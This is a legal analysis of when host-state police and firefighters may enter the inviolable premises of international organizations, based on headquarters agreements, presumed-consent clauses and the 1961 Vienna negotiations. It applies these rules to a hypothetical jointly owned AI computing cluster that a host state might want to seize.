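# Emergency Entry by Host Authorities into the Premises of International Organizations

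## Inviolable premises and the problem of emergencies

An international organization is a body that states create by treaty and that has a legal personality separate from theirs. The United Nations is the best known; others run a criminal court or check that countries have destroyed their chemical weapons. Because these organizations have no territory, their offices and laboratories are located in a host state. The organization and the host state sign a headquarters agreement (also called a seat agreement or host country agreement), a treaty that covers the organization's premises, property and staff. A central promise in these treaties is that the premises are inviolable, meaning that the host's police, inspectors and firefighters may not enter without the organization's consent.

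A body can expect this protection only if it counts as an international organization. *Protection and Effective Functioning of International Organizations* (Dikker Hupkes, 2009), a Leiden University report meant to help the Dutch authorities protect the organizations in The Hague, gives four criteria: an international agreement establishes the body, its members are mainly states or other international organizations, international law governs it rather than the law of any one country, and it has at least one organ with a will distinct from that of its members. Shell does not qualify, however many countries it works in. Neither does IATA, the airline trade association, which sent the Dutch foreign ministry extensive legal briefs asking for recognition, presumably for the tax privileges, but did not receive it. A joint venture that states set up under one country's law does not qualify either.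 It is a legal person of that country, even if every founder is a government.

Inviolable premises remain under the host's sovereignty, and the host's law generally applies there, so a theft in the canteen is still a theft under local law. But the host gives up the power to enter and enforce that law on its own initiative. Dikker Hupkes derives this arrangement from a more basic rule, that a host should take all appropriate measures to ensure that the organization can function.

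### Staying out and keeping others out

Inviolability places two duties on the host, according to a speech to diplomats by de Serpa Soares (2024), then the UN's chief lawyer. State agents may not enter the premises, or physically interfere with them in some other way, without the organization's prior consent. The host must also take all appropriate measures to stop private persons from breaking in or doing damage. A 1946 convention declares the UN's premises inviolable and separately protects the organization's property from search and seizure. De Serpa Soares stressed that the convention makes no exception for armed conflict, civil unrest or other emergencies.

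He also found the rule similar to the one for embassies, except that the UN's protection does not depend on reciprocity. A government that storms an embassy has to worry about its own embassy in the other country, but an international organization has no country in which it hosts embassies.

His strict reading calls for some caution, because he was speaking as the organization's own counsel and his cases involved bombardments in Gaza, not emergencies such as a kitchen fire. Even he accepted that the general law of international responsibility might excuse what would otherwise be a breach.

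Suppose an intruder sets fire to an organization's archive at three on a Sunday morning. The city fire brigade receives the alarm, but the gate is locked, the guard does not answer, and the Director General is on a plane. Firefighters are officials of the host state, so if they cut the lock, the host breaks its promise not to enter without consent. But the host has also promised to protect the building from private persons, and it breaks that promise if the firefighters wait in the street.

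The host's duty to protect the premises conflicts less clearly with its duty to stay out when a short circuit starts the fire, because de Serpa Soares phrased the duty to protect as a duty against people. Dikker Hupkes's more basic rule can still support a duty to protect against such a fire, since an organization cannot function if its premises burn down, but a lawyer for the host would have some room to argue that the fire brigade was not obliged to enter. Few hosts would want to win that argument, because fire can spread to neighbouring property and the host also has duties to the people there.

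Many headquarters agreements address emergencies through presumed consent. The parties agree in advance that, in a fire or similar emergency requiring prompt protective action, the head of the organization (a Secretary-General, Director General or Registrar, or anyone authorized to act for that officer) is presumed to have consented to entry. Officials still formally need consent, but the agreement supplies it when nobody is there to give it, so firefighters can force entry without putting the host in breach. Not every organization has accepted such a clause; the main agreements for the UN in New York and the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna contain none.

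Under the emergency-entry clause, someone has to decide quickly, and with poor information, whether there is an emergency, and that person will often be a host official outside the premises. The host could therefore claim a false emergency to get in. This risk seems tolerable for an archive, because few hosts want the archive badly enough to invent a fire. It is more worrying for a building full of machines that the host would very much like to have.

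### Proposals for AI clusters that several states own

An AI cluster is a large set of specialized chips, with the power, cooling and networks they need, on which developers train and run AI models. A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere. A handful of companies, mostly American, own the largest clusters. Several authors propose putting a cluster under an organization owned jointly by a group of states, so that no government could use it alone.

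An early version, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), proposed a single multinational developer of advanced AI and a moratorium on all others, for the sake of safety. The more recent motive is dependence on the United States. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models and barred OpenAI from a public release, and later lifted both restrictions. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) treats the episode as a reminder that much of the world gets its best AI only as long as Washington allows it. The paper reports that some now want countries to pool resources and build frontier models (the most capable ones) and hardware together, but it finds leverage over some chokepoint in the supply chain to be the most robust strategy.

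CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the favourite model for such plans and connects them to the law of premises. Chatham House, writing about a possible "CERN for AI", points out that CERN's convention makes it an intergovernmental organization with privileges and immunities, and that this status, together with direct government funding, insulates it from political pressure. That may well be true of a physics laboratory, but it is less clear that it would be true of a site full of scarce chips. Much depends on what a plan provides for the country that hosts them.

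*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest European-leaning plan. It proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with real talent and computing capacity but too small to keep up with the United States or China alone. The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than it has members, so at least some members would depend on machines in another country. The blueprint recommends that the partnership minimize its use of computing capacity that is located in non-member states or owned by foreign entities, because a foreign provider could insert vulnerabilities, manipulate a model's behaviour, or cut off access in a crisis. It adds that better hardware security might one day make it much harder for a provider to exploit its physical access. A member that hosts a core facility would have the same physical access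 as a foreign provider, but the blueprint sets no rule for what that member may do.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) confronts the host directly. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The model is Intelsat, the treaty organization that ran communications satellites. There would be nine founding members; the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, and half the computing capacity would stand on its soil. The danger in view is that the United States takes full control of the data centres once AGI exists. Against it the plan has two devices:

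- Kill switches for the data centres, to which the leadership of every founding member has access.
- Encryption of the model weights, with parts held in each founding state, so that decryption needs the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

Both are technical, and the second is qualified by the phrase "if technically feasible". The draft treaty in the appendix specifies where the computers are located and who owns the models, but it has no article on inviolable premises or entry by officials. This omission seems odd, because a host whose people are already inside might disable a kill switch before anyone else uses it. The devices therefore make it more important to know who may enter and on what grounds.

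Other plans bear on the question mainly through where they put the machines and what legal form they choose. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a public-private partnership of the United States and its allies, which would pool money for joint infrastructure. A cluster typically costs around ten times as much as the training run it carries out, so it makes sense to share the cluster. If it stood in the United States, the leading member would also be the host. In Europe, the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* favours a Joint Undertaking, a type of research body that the EU treaties provide for, at a cost of 30 to 35 billion euros over three years. The same think tank's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimates that the project would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips on at most five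 separate campuses. If they were split evenly over five campuses, a host that seized its own would get 40,000 of them, which is still a great deal of computing power.

Joint Undertakings for computing already exist. *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) reports that Canada joined the European supercomputing body on 30 October 2026. The body selects "hosting entities" for its supercomputers. This arrangement suggests a risk for any shared cluster, because a national computing centre's hall may not count as the organization's premises, even if the organization owns the machine inside.

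The newest and least hypothetical project is the European Future AI Initiative, which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), it pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) describes a non-profit project with 800 million euros in private pledges over five years, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than a billion euros and a start in the second quarter of 2027. Under Dikker Hupkes's test, the backing of seven governments does not make the laboratory an international organization. If the founders set it up under one member's law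 and no treaty gives it special protection, that member's police can enter it on the same terms as any other laboratory in the country.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes leaving development to companies with shareholders in many countries, rather than to an international organization, and trying to reduce the risk of expropriation. It argues that this is more practical than a CERN or an Intelsat if AGI is close. Private ownership does not remove the concern about the host, however. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, which discusses American projects in the Gulf, includes both ownership and the host-country environment among the sources of risk.

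The cluster plans lack drafting detail that is easier to find in the related field of "digital embassies", which let a state keep its data on another state's territory under special legal protection. ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* summarizes a framework in which negotiators settle immunities, access rights and disclosure to the host as part of the legal basis.

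### The example cluster

None of these plans yet includes a site with a known floor plan and a signed headquarters agreement, so this section uses a hypothetical one. It is a cluster of 100,000 AI chips in three halls that draws 150 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling and networks. An organization of ten states owns it, and a duty officer is always present.

The fictional site is realistic in scale. Abecassis and colleagues expected five European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. In July, Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported that the EU had raised the number to seven.

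Two of the invented facts matter more than the rest. First, one of the ten states is the host, and the other nine have paid for machines that they cannot physically reach without crossing its territory. Second, the cluster has a duty officer, so there is always somebody to ask for permission to enter, unlike at the archive with the locked gate. The duty officer's answer counts as the organization's only if the head of the organization has given the officer authority to answer.

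Suppose the headquarters agreement for this site contains an emergency clause. How broadly can the host interpret it if a cooling pump fails or a cyberattack is suspected, but there is no fire? And if the host really wants the machines, how much would the clause help it get them?

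## Which agreements allow emergency entry

This report assumes that the example cluster has an emergency clause. For a real building, someone has to check whether there is one, and the answer is often in a different document from the first one they open.

### Finding the text that governs a site

The headquarters agreement between the United Nations (1947) and the United States protects only offices inside a "headquarters district". An annex places the district in Manhattan, between First Avenue and the Franklin D. Roosevelt Drive, from East 42nd Street to East 48th, and supplements can add other buildings. One supplement (United Nations, 1966) covered leased premises, parts of which other tenants still held under subleases. Each part joined the district on the day the UN took it over. Under a later supplement (United Nations, 1969), premises left the district once the Secretary-General notified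 the United States that the Secretariat no longer had offices there. City inspectors may therefore be free to enter a floor that was inviolable a month earlier. A UN spokesperson told Inner City Press (2013) that the Albano building, like "some other office premises" the UN leases in the city, belonged to the district. Presumably others do not, so each lease has to be checked separately.

Under the 1957 agreement printed in IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria* (1959), any building where the agency holds a meeting with the government's consent temporarily becomes part of its Vienna headquarters. A hired conference hall can therefore have the protection of a headquarters for a week. Austria gave Interpol a similar arrangement for an academy, in an agreement that the Austrian Parliament has published.

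If the building is inside the boundary, the first place to look for an emergency clause is the article on inviolability, though drafters sometimes put it elsewhere. The agreement between the Netherlands and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has it in a paragraph about fire regulations. The clause may also be outside the treaty. Dikker Hupkes advises hosts whose agreements lack one to address emergency entry in a side letter or an exchange of notes, so a lawyer who finds nothing in the treaty still has to ask the foreign ministry and the organization what else they have signed.

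It is also easy to read an outdated treaty, because old texts stay in libraries and on websites long after the parties have replaced them. In 1967 the United Nations concluded an agreement with Austria on the headquarters of its industrial development organization, UNIDO. In June 1998 Austria's law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, printed a new agreement with UNIDO itself as the party, *Abkommen zwischen der Republik Österreich und der Organisation der Vereinten Nationen* (1998).

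The last relevant agreement is the general treaty on privileges and immunities, which for the UN is the 1946 convention. According to a UN note on the 1967 draft for UNIDO, the headquarters agreement fills gaps in the convention and elaborates some of its provisions rather than repeating it. Under Section 26 of the UN's agreement with the United States, where the two texts overlap, both apply wherever possible and neither narrows the other, but the headquarters agreement prevails in a case of "absolute conflict".

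That rule would matter if the UN and the United States ever added an emergency clause to their headquarters agreement. The UN could object that presumed consent narrows the convention's unqualified rule of inviolability. The United States could reply that presumed consent is still consent, so it narrows nothing, and that the headquarters agreement prevails if the two texts cannot be reconciled. The United States seems to have the stronger argument.

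The IAEA's general agreement on privileges is less open to dispute. Section 36, as printed in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1975), protects any privileges a state grants the agency as host of its headquarters. It also permits supplemental agreements that extend or curtail the general terms. Austria and the agency could therefore add an emergency clause through a short supplemental agreement.

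### The main texts for New York and Vienna

Two of the best-known headquarters agreements make no provision for firefighters to enter a burning building.

Under Section 9(a) of the United Nations agreement, federal, state and local officials, "whether administrative, judicial, military or police", may enter the district on official duties only with the Secretary-General's consent and on conditions the Secretary-General accepts. This rule covers the city's firefighters, and the section makes no separate provision for fires. Section 9(a) of the IAEA agreement has almost the same structure. It requires the consent of the Director General, or of an officer designated to act for the Director General, and covers anyone "exercising any public authority" in Austria. Neither section presumes consent in an emergency.

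Whether a later supplement filled the gap is a more open question for Vienna than for New York. The New York supplements of 1966 and 1969 are about which premises belong to the district. The 1957 Vienna agreement leaves the definition of the agency's site to supplements, and the agency's present home, the Vienna International Centre, opened only in 1979. IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria*, an index of the texts, lists a 1970 modification under the name of the headquarters agreement itself and a consolidated set of six agreements from 1975. An addendum of 1983 contains seven more, some of them three-way agreements with the UN, and further supplements followed in 1996 and 1999. One supplement, IAEA's *Agreement between the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Republic of Austria*, covers the agency's laboratories at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna.

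The index gives dates and titles but not terms. It is safe to conclude that the main agreement contains no presumption of consent, but the 1957 text alone does not show whether one applies on a particular floor of the Vienna International Centre. The 1983 addendum is the best starting point for anyone advising the fire brigade there.

Unlike the IAEA's main agreement, Austria's agreement with the commission preparing for the nuclear test-ban treaty has a clause on emergency entry. The commission also has its seat in the Vienna International Centre. Section 16(a) of CTBTO's *Agreement between the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Organization* begins with the usual rule of inviolability and consent. It then lets Austrian officials presume permission "in the event of fire or life-threatening emergency", but obliges them to leave at once if the commission's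 head asks. Both Austria and an international organization dealing with nuclear secrets were therefore willing to accept such a clause in 1997. If only the main agreements apply, a fire crew following smoke from the commission's corridor into the IAEA's would need actual consent to continue.

### Fire codes and utility workers

Both older agreements preserve the host's fire code. Section 8 of the United Nations agreement lets the UN make regulations for the district that override inconsistent American law, but it ends with an exception: "This section shall not prevent the reasonable application of fire protection regulations" of the American authorities. Section 8(c) of the IAEA agreement makes the same exception for Austrian fire and sanitary regulations.

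This exception stops the UN from using its own regulations to avoid the reasonable application of the local fire code. It does not create a right of entry, because it applies only to "this section" and the rule on who may enter is in Section 9. The fire code therefore applies inside the building, but the fire marshal has no right to enter to check compliance.

The CTBTO agreement supports this reading. It has both the fire-code sentence, in Section 15(c), and the presumption of permission, in Section 16(a). If Section 15(c) already allowed firefighters to enter a burning building, Section 16(a) would not have needed to mention fire. This is only suggestive, because treaty drafters often repeat themselves to be safe.

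Small changes in the opening words can make such a sentence much stronger. The OPCW's version begins "This Article", and Dikker Hupkes sees it as an exceptional limitation on inviolability, separate from the presumption of consent that follows it. An agreement for a UN institute, reproduced in the legal database vLex, goes further. It says "Nothing in this Agreement" is to prevent the reasonable application of measures to protect the premises against fire "or other emergency requiring prompt protective action". This wording also covers the inviolability article, and it preserves measures, whereas the New York and Vienna agreements preserve only regulations. The sentence comes close to being an emergency clause, but it doesn't mention consent, so a search for "presumed", "assumed" or "deemed" would miss it.

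The host's utility workers have better access than its firefighters. In Annex 2 of the United Nations agreement, the Secretary-General agrees to give passes to authorized city and state employees so that they can inspect, repair, rebuild and move the pipes, conduits, mains and sewers inside the district. Section 12(c) of the IAEA agreement obliges the Director General to make suitable arrangements for similar work on request, under conditions that do not unreasonably disturb the agency. Neither provision requires an emergency, but the organization still controls entry because the Secretary-General must issue the passes and the Director General must make the arrangements.

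Both agreements list fire protection among the public services, such as refuse collection and snow removal, that the host supplies to the extent that the head of the organization requests them. This is probably enough in an ordinary fire, when a guard calls the fire brigade. The call counts as a request for the service and, if the guard has the authority, as consent to entry. The provision is harder to apply when nobody calls.

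### New York City's fire inspectors at the UN

A dispute in New York tested the fire-code sentence. The NYC Mayor's Office for International Affairs gives the city's account in *Managing the Local and the Global*. The UN buildings were more than fifty years old and did not comply with modern codes, and the city had never carried out a full fire-safety inspection there before 2006. The city first asked for one in 2005, and Secretary-General Kofi Annan gave permission in June 2006, after more than a year of negotiations (NYN Media's *Which NYC Buildings Aren't Beholden to City Inspectors?* (2014) gives the wait as nine months). In January 2007 the city sent the UN 866 directives to correct violations.

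The two sides then disagreed about how much the UN had done. According to Insurance Journal (2007), Bloomberg wrote on 30 October that the UN had corrected only 20 percent of the violations, and he threatened to stop school visits. Alicia Bárcena, the UN's head of management, replied on 5 November that it had addressed 40 percent. According to the city's later account, the UN had started on about half, but some of the most urgent fire violations remained despite its promises.

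On 10 January 2008 the State Department recorded an agreement that the UN would voluntarily comply with the city's safety codes, but the dispute continued. The New York Sun's *City Halts Public School Visits to U.N. Over Safety* reports that on 8 September the city's commissioner for international affairs, Marjorie Tiven, wrote of "profound disappointment" and suspended all school trips to the UN. Relations recovered during the renovation of the complex. By 2013 the fire department was visiting on a schedule agreed with the UN, with monthly fire-prevention inspections and fire-company inspections every two weeks.

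In a footnote, the NYC Mayor's Office for International Affairs argues that Section 8 can only mean the city's fire code, since neither the federal government nor the state runs a fire service in New York. Yet it bases the inspectors' right to enter on Section 9 and the Secretary-General's consent, and it accepts that the city cannot automatically compel access or enforce compliance. The city takes this position even though it had the most to gain from a broader reading. It also negotiated for a year and resorted to keeping schoolchildren away, which it would hardly have done if it believed the fire-code sentence gave it a right to enter.

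All of this concerned planned inspections, when there was time to ask permission. It is poor evidence of what the fire department would do if it saw smoke coming from the Secretariat building and could not reach anyone inside.

### Agreements that presume consent

Clauses that presume consent are common elsewhere. They differ mainly in which kinds of events trigger them and whether officials must first try and fail to reach the head of the organization. Dikker Hupkes reproduces several from Dutch agreements. The CTBTO clause comes from an Austrian agreement, and the Austrian Federal Chancellery has published another agreement with such a clause, on the office of a different organization.

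| Organization and host | Date | Event | Only if the head of the organization is out of reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran–US Claims Tribunal, Netherlands | 1990 | Fire or other disaster requiring prompt protective action | Yes |
| OPCW, Netherlands | 1997 | None named; the clause follows the fire-code sentence | Yes |
| Test-ban commission, Austria | 1997 | Fire or life-threatening emergency | No |
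| Permanent Court of Arbitration, Netherlands | 1999 | Any situation posing an immediate threat to life or property | Yes |
| International Criminal Court, Netherlands | 2007 | Fire or other emergency requiring prompt protective action, or reasonable cause to believe that one has occurred or is about to | Yes |
| Special Tribunal for Lebanon, Netherlands | 2007 | Same as the International Criminal Court | Yes |
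| Office of an organization, Austria | – | Fire or other such emergency, if immediate protective measures are required | No |

The last column matters for the example cluster because a duty officer is always present there. Under a clause like the Claims Tribunal's, officials cannot presume permission to enter if they can speak to an officer with authority to answer. Under a clause like the test-ban commission's, they could presume permission even with the officer present, though in Vienna the officer could then tell them to leave if authorized to speak for the head of the organization.

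The OPCW agreement presumes the Director-General's consent to entry if neither the Director-General nor an authorized representative "can be reached in time", but it does not specify what "in time" refers to. The preceding sentence concerns fire regulations, so the drafters presumably had a fire in mind. Dikker Hupkes remarks that the clause does not require officials to try to obtain express consent. That is hard to reconcile with the wording, because officials cannot know that someone is out of reach without trying to reach them.

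### Who had a clause in the Netherlands in 2009

The Netherlands hosts many organizations, so its agreements are a reasonable sample of what one government will sign. Dikker Hupkes reviewed them in 2009 and cited nineteen agreements and protocols with some form of emergency clause. Thirteen, including the OPCW's, presume consent only when officials cannot obtain it in time. The other six omit that condition: the agreements for the European Space Agency's technical centre, the UN Environment Programme, the International Organization for Migration, the Common Fund for Commodities and an agricultural centre, and the European Patent Organisation's protocol.

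The kind of organization is a better guide to an agreement's wording than the date. In 1990 the Dutch agreed to the condition with the Claims Tribunal but not with the migration organization, and they included it for the Benelux trademark office in 2007 but not for the space agency in 2008. The longest version, which lets officials act on reasonable cause to believe that an emergency is about to happen, appears in the agreements of the criminal courts and tribunals and of Europol and Eurojust, the EU's bodies for police and judicial cooperation. Dikker Hupkes sees its benefit in the case of an imminent terrorist attack, which a court that tries people for war crimes has reason to expect. The wording goes back at least to the Yugoslavia tribunal's agreement of 1994.

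Six bodies had no clause:

- Eurocontrol, the air traffic organization
- NATO's communications agency, then called the C3 Agency
- NATO's joint force headquarters at Brunssum
- the Nederlandse Taalunie, which looks after the Dutch language
- the representation office of the European Parliament
- the representation office of the European Commission

The Taalunie's treaty needed no emergency entry clause because it had no rule of inviolability. The two EU offices had no separate agreement with the Netherlands and relied on a general protocol that declares their premises inviolable. Dikker Hupkes gives no reason for the lack of a clause for NATO. A Council of Europe committee had suggested that an organization with its own emergency services may not need one, and a military headquarters is a plausible example.

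Some agreements contain security clauses, which can be far broader than emergency clauses. The European Patent Organisation's protocol reserves each member state's right to take "all precautions necessary in the interests of its security". Swiss agreements with the International Labour Organization and the World Intellectual Property Organization also contain security clauses, as does Canada's with the International Civil Aviation Organization. Dikker Hupkes found none in the seat agreements that the Netherlands had concluded, and regards such clauses as a serious threat to the privileges they qualify. A host that wanted an organization's machines would find a security clause more useful than a clause about fires.

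### Computing sites

Of these organizations, the test-ban commission most resembles the owner of a computing cluster. Computers at its data centre in Vienna process readings from monitoring stations around the world to detect signs of a nuclear explosion. The CTBTO agreement expressly allows the commission to install and run computer equipment but has no separate rule on entry for it, so the clause that covers the offices also covers the computers, provided they are within the seat. That clause applies in a "fire or life-threatening emergency", a condition that suits offices better than server halls, where a failure can destroy a great deal of equipment without endangering anyone.

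Section 12(a) of the same agreement could matter more to a large computing site. It lets the commission set up technical facilities of any type, subject to appropriate safeguards. If a facility might endanger health or safety or interfere with property, the commission must agree on those safeguards with the Austrian authorities. Section 5 of the IAEA agreement is almost identical. A site with large battery rooms and diesel tanks would probably fall under this requirement. The safeguards agreed with the host before any emergency might well cover access, so the document recording them belongs on the list of papers to find.

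Computing sites are also often far from the headquarters whose agreement is easiest to look up. The European weather centre has its headquarters in Reading, England, but its supercomputers are in Bologna under a separate agreement with Italy, so the rules for firefighters in Reading do not apply there. Estonia's "data embassy", a store of government data in a Luxembourg data centre, is based on a treaty between the two states. Drafters could use the treaty as a model, but it is not evidence of what a host has conceded to an international organization, because none is involved.

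At the example cluster, the utility provisions might be used for entry more often than any others. An office building needs only occasional visits from the electricity company, but a site that draws 150 megawatts has its own high-voltage connection, and the grid operator will want regular access to it. If the agreement copied New York's Annex 2, the organization would have promised passes to the host's authorized utility employees for as long as the site existed, without anyone having to declare an emergency. The passes might cover only the substation or the three halls as well, depending on where the drafters thought the utilities ended and the cluster began.

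## Entry where the agreement has no emergency clause

Neither the main agreement for the IAEA's premises in the Vienna International Centre nor the one for the UN's Secretariat tower in New York has an emergency clause. Suppose the city fire brigade receives an alarm about smoke coming from an IAEA floor or from the Secretariat tower, and nobody inside answers the telephone. Few lawyers would want the crew to wait outside, but they disagree about whether the law allows it to enter.

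### Reading consent into a silent agreement

Dikker Hupkes discusses three writers who would allow some entry without an emergency clause. Muller (1995) thought that written emergency clauses seem, "for all practical purposes", to express a general rule that applies in emergencies even when it is not written down. Brandon (1951) read exceptions into the New York agreement, under which the authorities may treat the UN's consent as implied after an act of God, in a case of force majeure, or when they believe in good faith that someone is about to commit a crime on the premises. Duffar (1982) suggested a right to enter the premises of organizations that carry out dangerous activities or lack an adequate security service, but conceded that this was controversial.

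These permissions differ greatly in scope. Brandon's would let the police enter UN premises on a suspicion about a crime, even if the crime had nothing to do with a fire. Duffar's would not cover most offices but could well cover the example cluster if it kept large batteries and diesel tanks. A duty officer's presence would not change that, because Duffar treats danger as a sufficient ground even where the organization has good security.

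The differences between emergency clauses complicate the argument for implying consent where an agreement has no such clause. Most of the Dutch clauses presume consent only when officials cannot obtain it in time, but some lack that condition. If a general rule underlies all the clauses, it is unclear which version reflects it. Implied consent could be limited to the case that nearly every version covers, a serious fire when nobody is available to ask, but it would then be hard to explain why states negotiate the clauses at all.

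A better argument starts from the host's duty to protect the premises. In the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 1015th meeting* (1969), the minutes of a UN body of jurists that drafts treaties, Elias argued that a text contradicts itself if it requires the host to protect a building but denies it the means of doing so. This helps a host less than it seems to, because Elias was asking the Commission to add an emergency clause to a draft that had none, and so assumed that the draft without one did not let the host in.

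Dikker Hupkes also denies that a host's duty to protect the premises permits it to enter them without consent. He argues that the duty derives from inviolability and so cannot limit it, and that a host can provide much of the protection from outside. He concludes that officials may assume consent only where a legal instrument explicitly provides for it. He admits that a host which stays outside when help is needed inside creates "a very unwanted situation", and proposes that the host and the organization agree on the matter beforehand.

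De Serpa Soares (2024), in *41st Annual Seminar for Diplomats on International Humanitarian Law*, took the strictest view, calling the inviolability of UN premises absolute. He noted that the main UN treaty on civil and political rights lets states suspend some of their obligations in a national emergency, while the 1946 convention on the UN's privileges has no such article. The contrast is a little unfair, since the human rights treaty dates from 1966 and can't show what the drafters of 1946 meant by leaving one out. Governments' arguments about the same point for embassies are more useful evidence of what they think such an omission means.

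### Why the embassy rule has no exception for fires

The convention that still governs embassies was negotiated at a conference in Vienna in 1961, where delegates worked from the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Intercourse and Immunities with commentaries* (1958). Article 20 of the draft made embassy premises inviolable and barred the host's agents from entering "save with the consent of the head of the mission", with no exception to the consent requirement. In the commentary, the Commission said that an embassy had only a moral duty to cooperate if the host needed its land to widen a road. The Commission left this duty out of the article so that readers would not mistake it for an exception.

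The Commission was more flexible about diplomats themselves. Its commentary accepts self-defence against a diplomat and, in exceptional circumstances, measures to stop one from committing a crime, although the article on personal inviolability mentions neither. The host could cite this to argue that an unqualified rule can have unwritten exceptions. The organization could give what seems a stronger reply, that the Commission noted such exceptions where it wanted them and noted none for premises a few pages earlier.

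At the conference, Ireland and Japan proposed an extra paragraph for exceptional emergencies. According to the United Nations record of the debate, Ireland's delegate, Waldron, was thinking of a fire in a building near the embassy while the head of mission was away and could not agree to measures essential to protect life and property. Mexico proposed a milder text that would have required the head of mission to cooperate with the local authorities in a fire, an epidemic or another extreme emergency, but would not have given the host a right to enter.

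Tunkin, for the Soviet Union, accepted that embassies could abuse their inviolability but thought it more dangerous to let the host judge whether circumstances were exceptional enough to justify entry without consent. Argentina's delegate, Bollini Shaw, made the same objection to the Irish–Japanese text and added that embassies need their inviolability most in times of public danger.

The United Nations' *22nd meeting of the Committee of the Whole* (1961) records the failure of the exception. Spain's delegate thought the Irish–Japanese paragraph would in effect nullify the article, and its sponsors withdrew it in favour of Mexico's text. Romania's delegate, Glaser, warned that hosts might use minor mishaps as a pretext to enter. France's delegate found it inconceivable that a head of mission would refuse precautions against an epidemic, and expected that people could deal with a fire without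 raising the question of violation. Czechoslovakia's delegate objected even to Mexico's text, arguing that a code of law should not turn a moral duty into a legal one. Tunisia's delegate, Bouziri, regretted the withdrawal and asked how it would respect an embassy's inviolability if the head of mission could not be found and the embassy burned down.

Canada tried to settle the matter without an amendment. Its delegate, Macdonald, described a fire on one or two floors of a city block that threatened appalling destruction if unchecked. Canada had considered proposing an exception but feared the wording might go too far. Macdonald instead stated an understanding that governments should interpret the article so that their missions would not "unduly prevent legitimate remedial measures in a genuine public emergency". He suggested that if the record showed that the Committee accepted this, it might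 be better to adopt no amendment. India's delegate fully supported him. Mexico then gave up its text on the understanding that nobody doubted a mission's duties, and the Committee adopted the article by 68 votes to none, with two abstentions.

The record does not show that the Committee agreed to the Canadian statement, which a host might cite as an agreed interpretation. The chairman attached an understanding to the vote, but it concerned the drafting of a Malayan amendment on the duty to protect. Turkey's delegate had told the same meeting that host officials should not enter without permission even in an emergency. Besides, Macdonald was describing how an embassy should behave, and he did not claim that the host could force entry if the embassy failed to answer.

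The delegates had considered the case of a burning building, had a text that dealt with it, and chose to trust heads of mission instead. This is strong evidence against implied consent for embassies, but weaker evidence against it for international organizations, because the UN's main agreements predate the conference and the delegates were worried about relations between governments that might be enemies. Still, de Serpa Soares himself relies on the similarity between the two rules, and a host can hardly claim that organizations, which cannot retaliate, need less protection than embassies.

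### Consulates, special missions and missions to organizations

The 1963 convention on consular relations gives consulates less protection than the 1961 convention on diplomatic relations gives embassies. The host state may assume that the head of a consulate consents to entry in a "fire or other disaster requiring prompt protective action", and officials do not have to look for that person first. The Iran–US Claims Tribunal's agreement with the Netherlands later used the same phrase, but it requires officials to look for the person in charge first.

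The next text concerned special missions, temporary delegations that one state sends to another for a particular task. The International Law Commission had put a presumption of consent in its draft, over the objections of several members who feared abuse. In 1968 the UN General Assembly's legal committee replaced it with an Argentine version, by 48 votes to 5 with 29 abstentions. Under this version, officials may assume consent only if the disaster seriously endangers public safety and they have been unable to obtain express consent. Argentina had opposed any exception in 1961, but this time the draft already contained one, and Argentina's version limited it. The wording became part of the Convention on Special Missions in 1969.

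In July 1969 the Commission turned to the permanent missions that states keep at the seats of organizations such as the UN. These are offices of states, so the rule on them does not govern the organization's own building, but they raise the same practical problem. Castañeda proposed adding the Argentine sentence. He argued that permanent missions usually occupy part of a shared building, so a fire there threatens more people than a fire in an embassy surrounded by a garden. Some members would have accepted a remark in the commentary instead. Castañeda replied that a commentary can help interpret a rule but cannot replace one, and that if the Commission wanted officials to be able to assume consent, "it must say so".

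Ustor disagreed with him, arguing that such emergencies were extremely rare and that officials usually dealt with them by getting the head of mission's consent. Ustor thought the general law would cover the remaining cases, since it required good faith from both sides and the normal rules did not prevail "in cases of extreme necessity". The sentence was omitted from the convention that states adopted in 1975, which follows the embassy model and has no presumption of consent.

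States therefore wrote the presumption into two of these four conventions and left it out of the other two. If Muller's general rule existed, this choice would have made no difference, and it is hard to see why governments would have spent so much effort on it. The history supports Dikker Hupkes's view that officials may presume consent where the parties have written that they may. But this does not settle whether a host that enters without consent acts unlawfully because, as Ustor's remark suggests, the host may still have an excuse.

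### How the UN has handled police and rescue services

The practice of the parties to the New York agreement is also evidence against Brandon's reading. The UN Secretariat's *The Practice of the United Nations, the Specialized Agencies* (1967), a study for the International Law Commission, describes how the New York police asked in 1949, while the headquarters was being built, to enter the site to make inspections and enforce the law. The Secretary-General gave written permission on 1 July for them to pursue criminals, remove vagrants and check safety precautions. He added that in a disaster he would "welcome the immediate entrance of the competent authorities", and asked only to be told at once of any investigation so that a UN representative could take part from the start.

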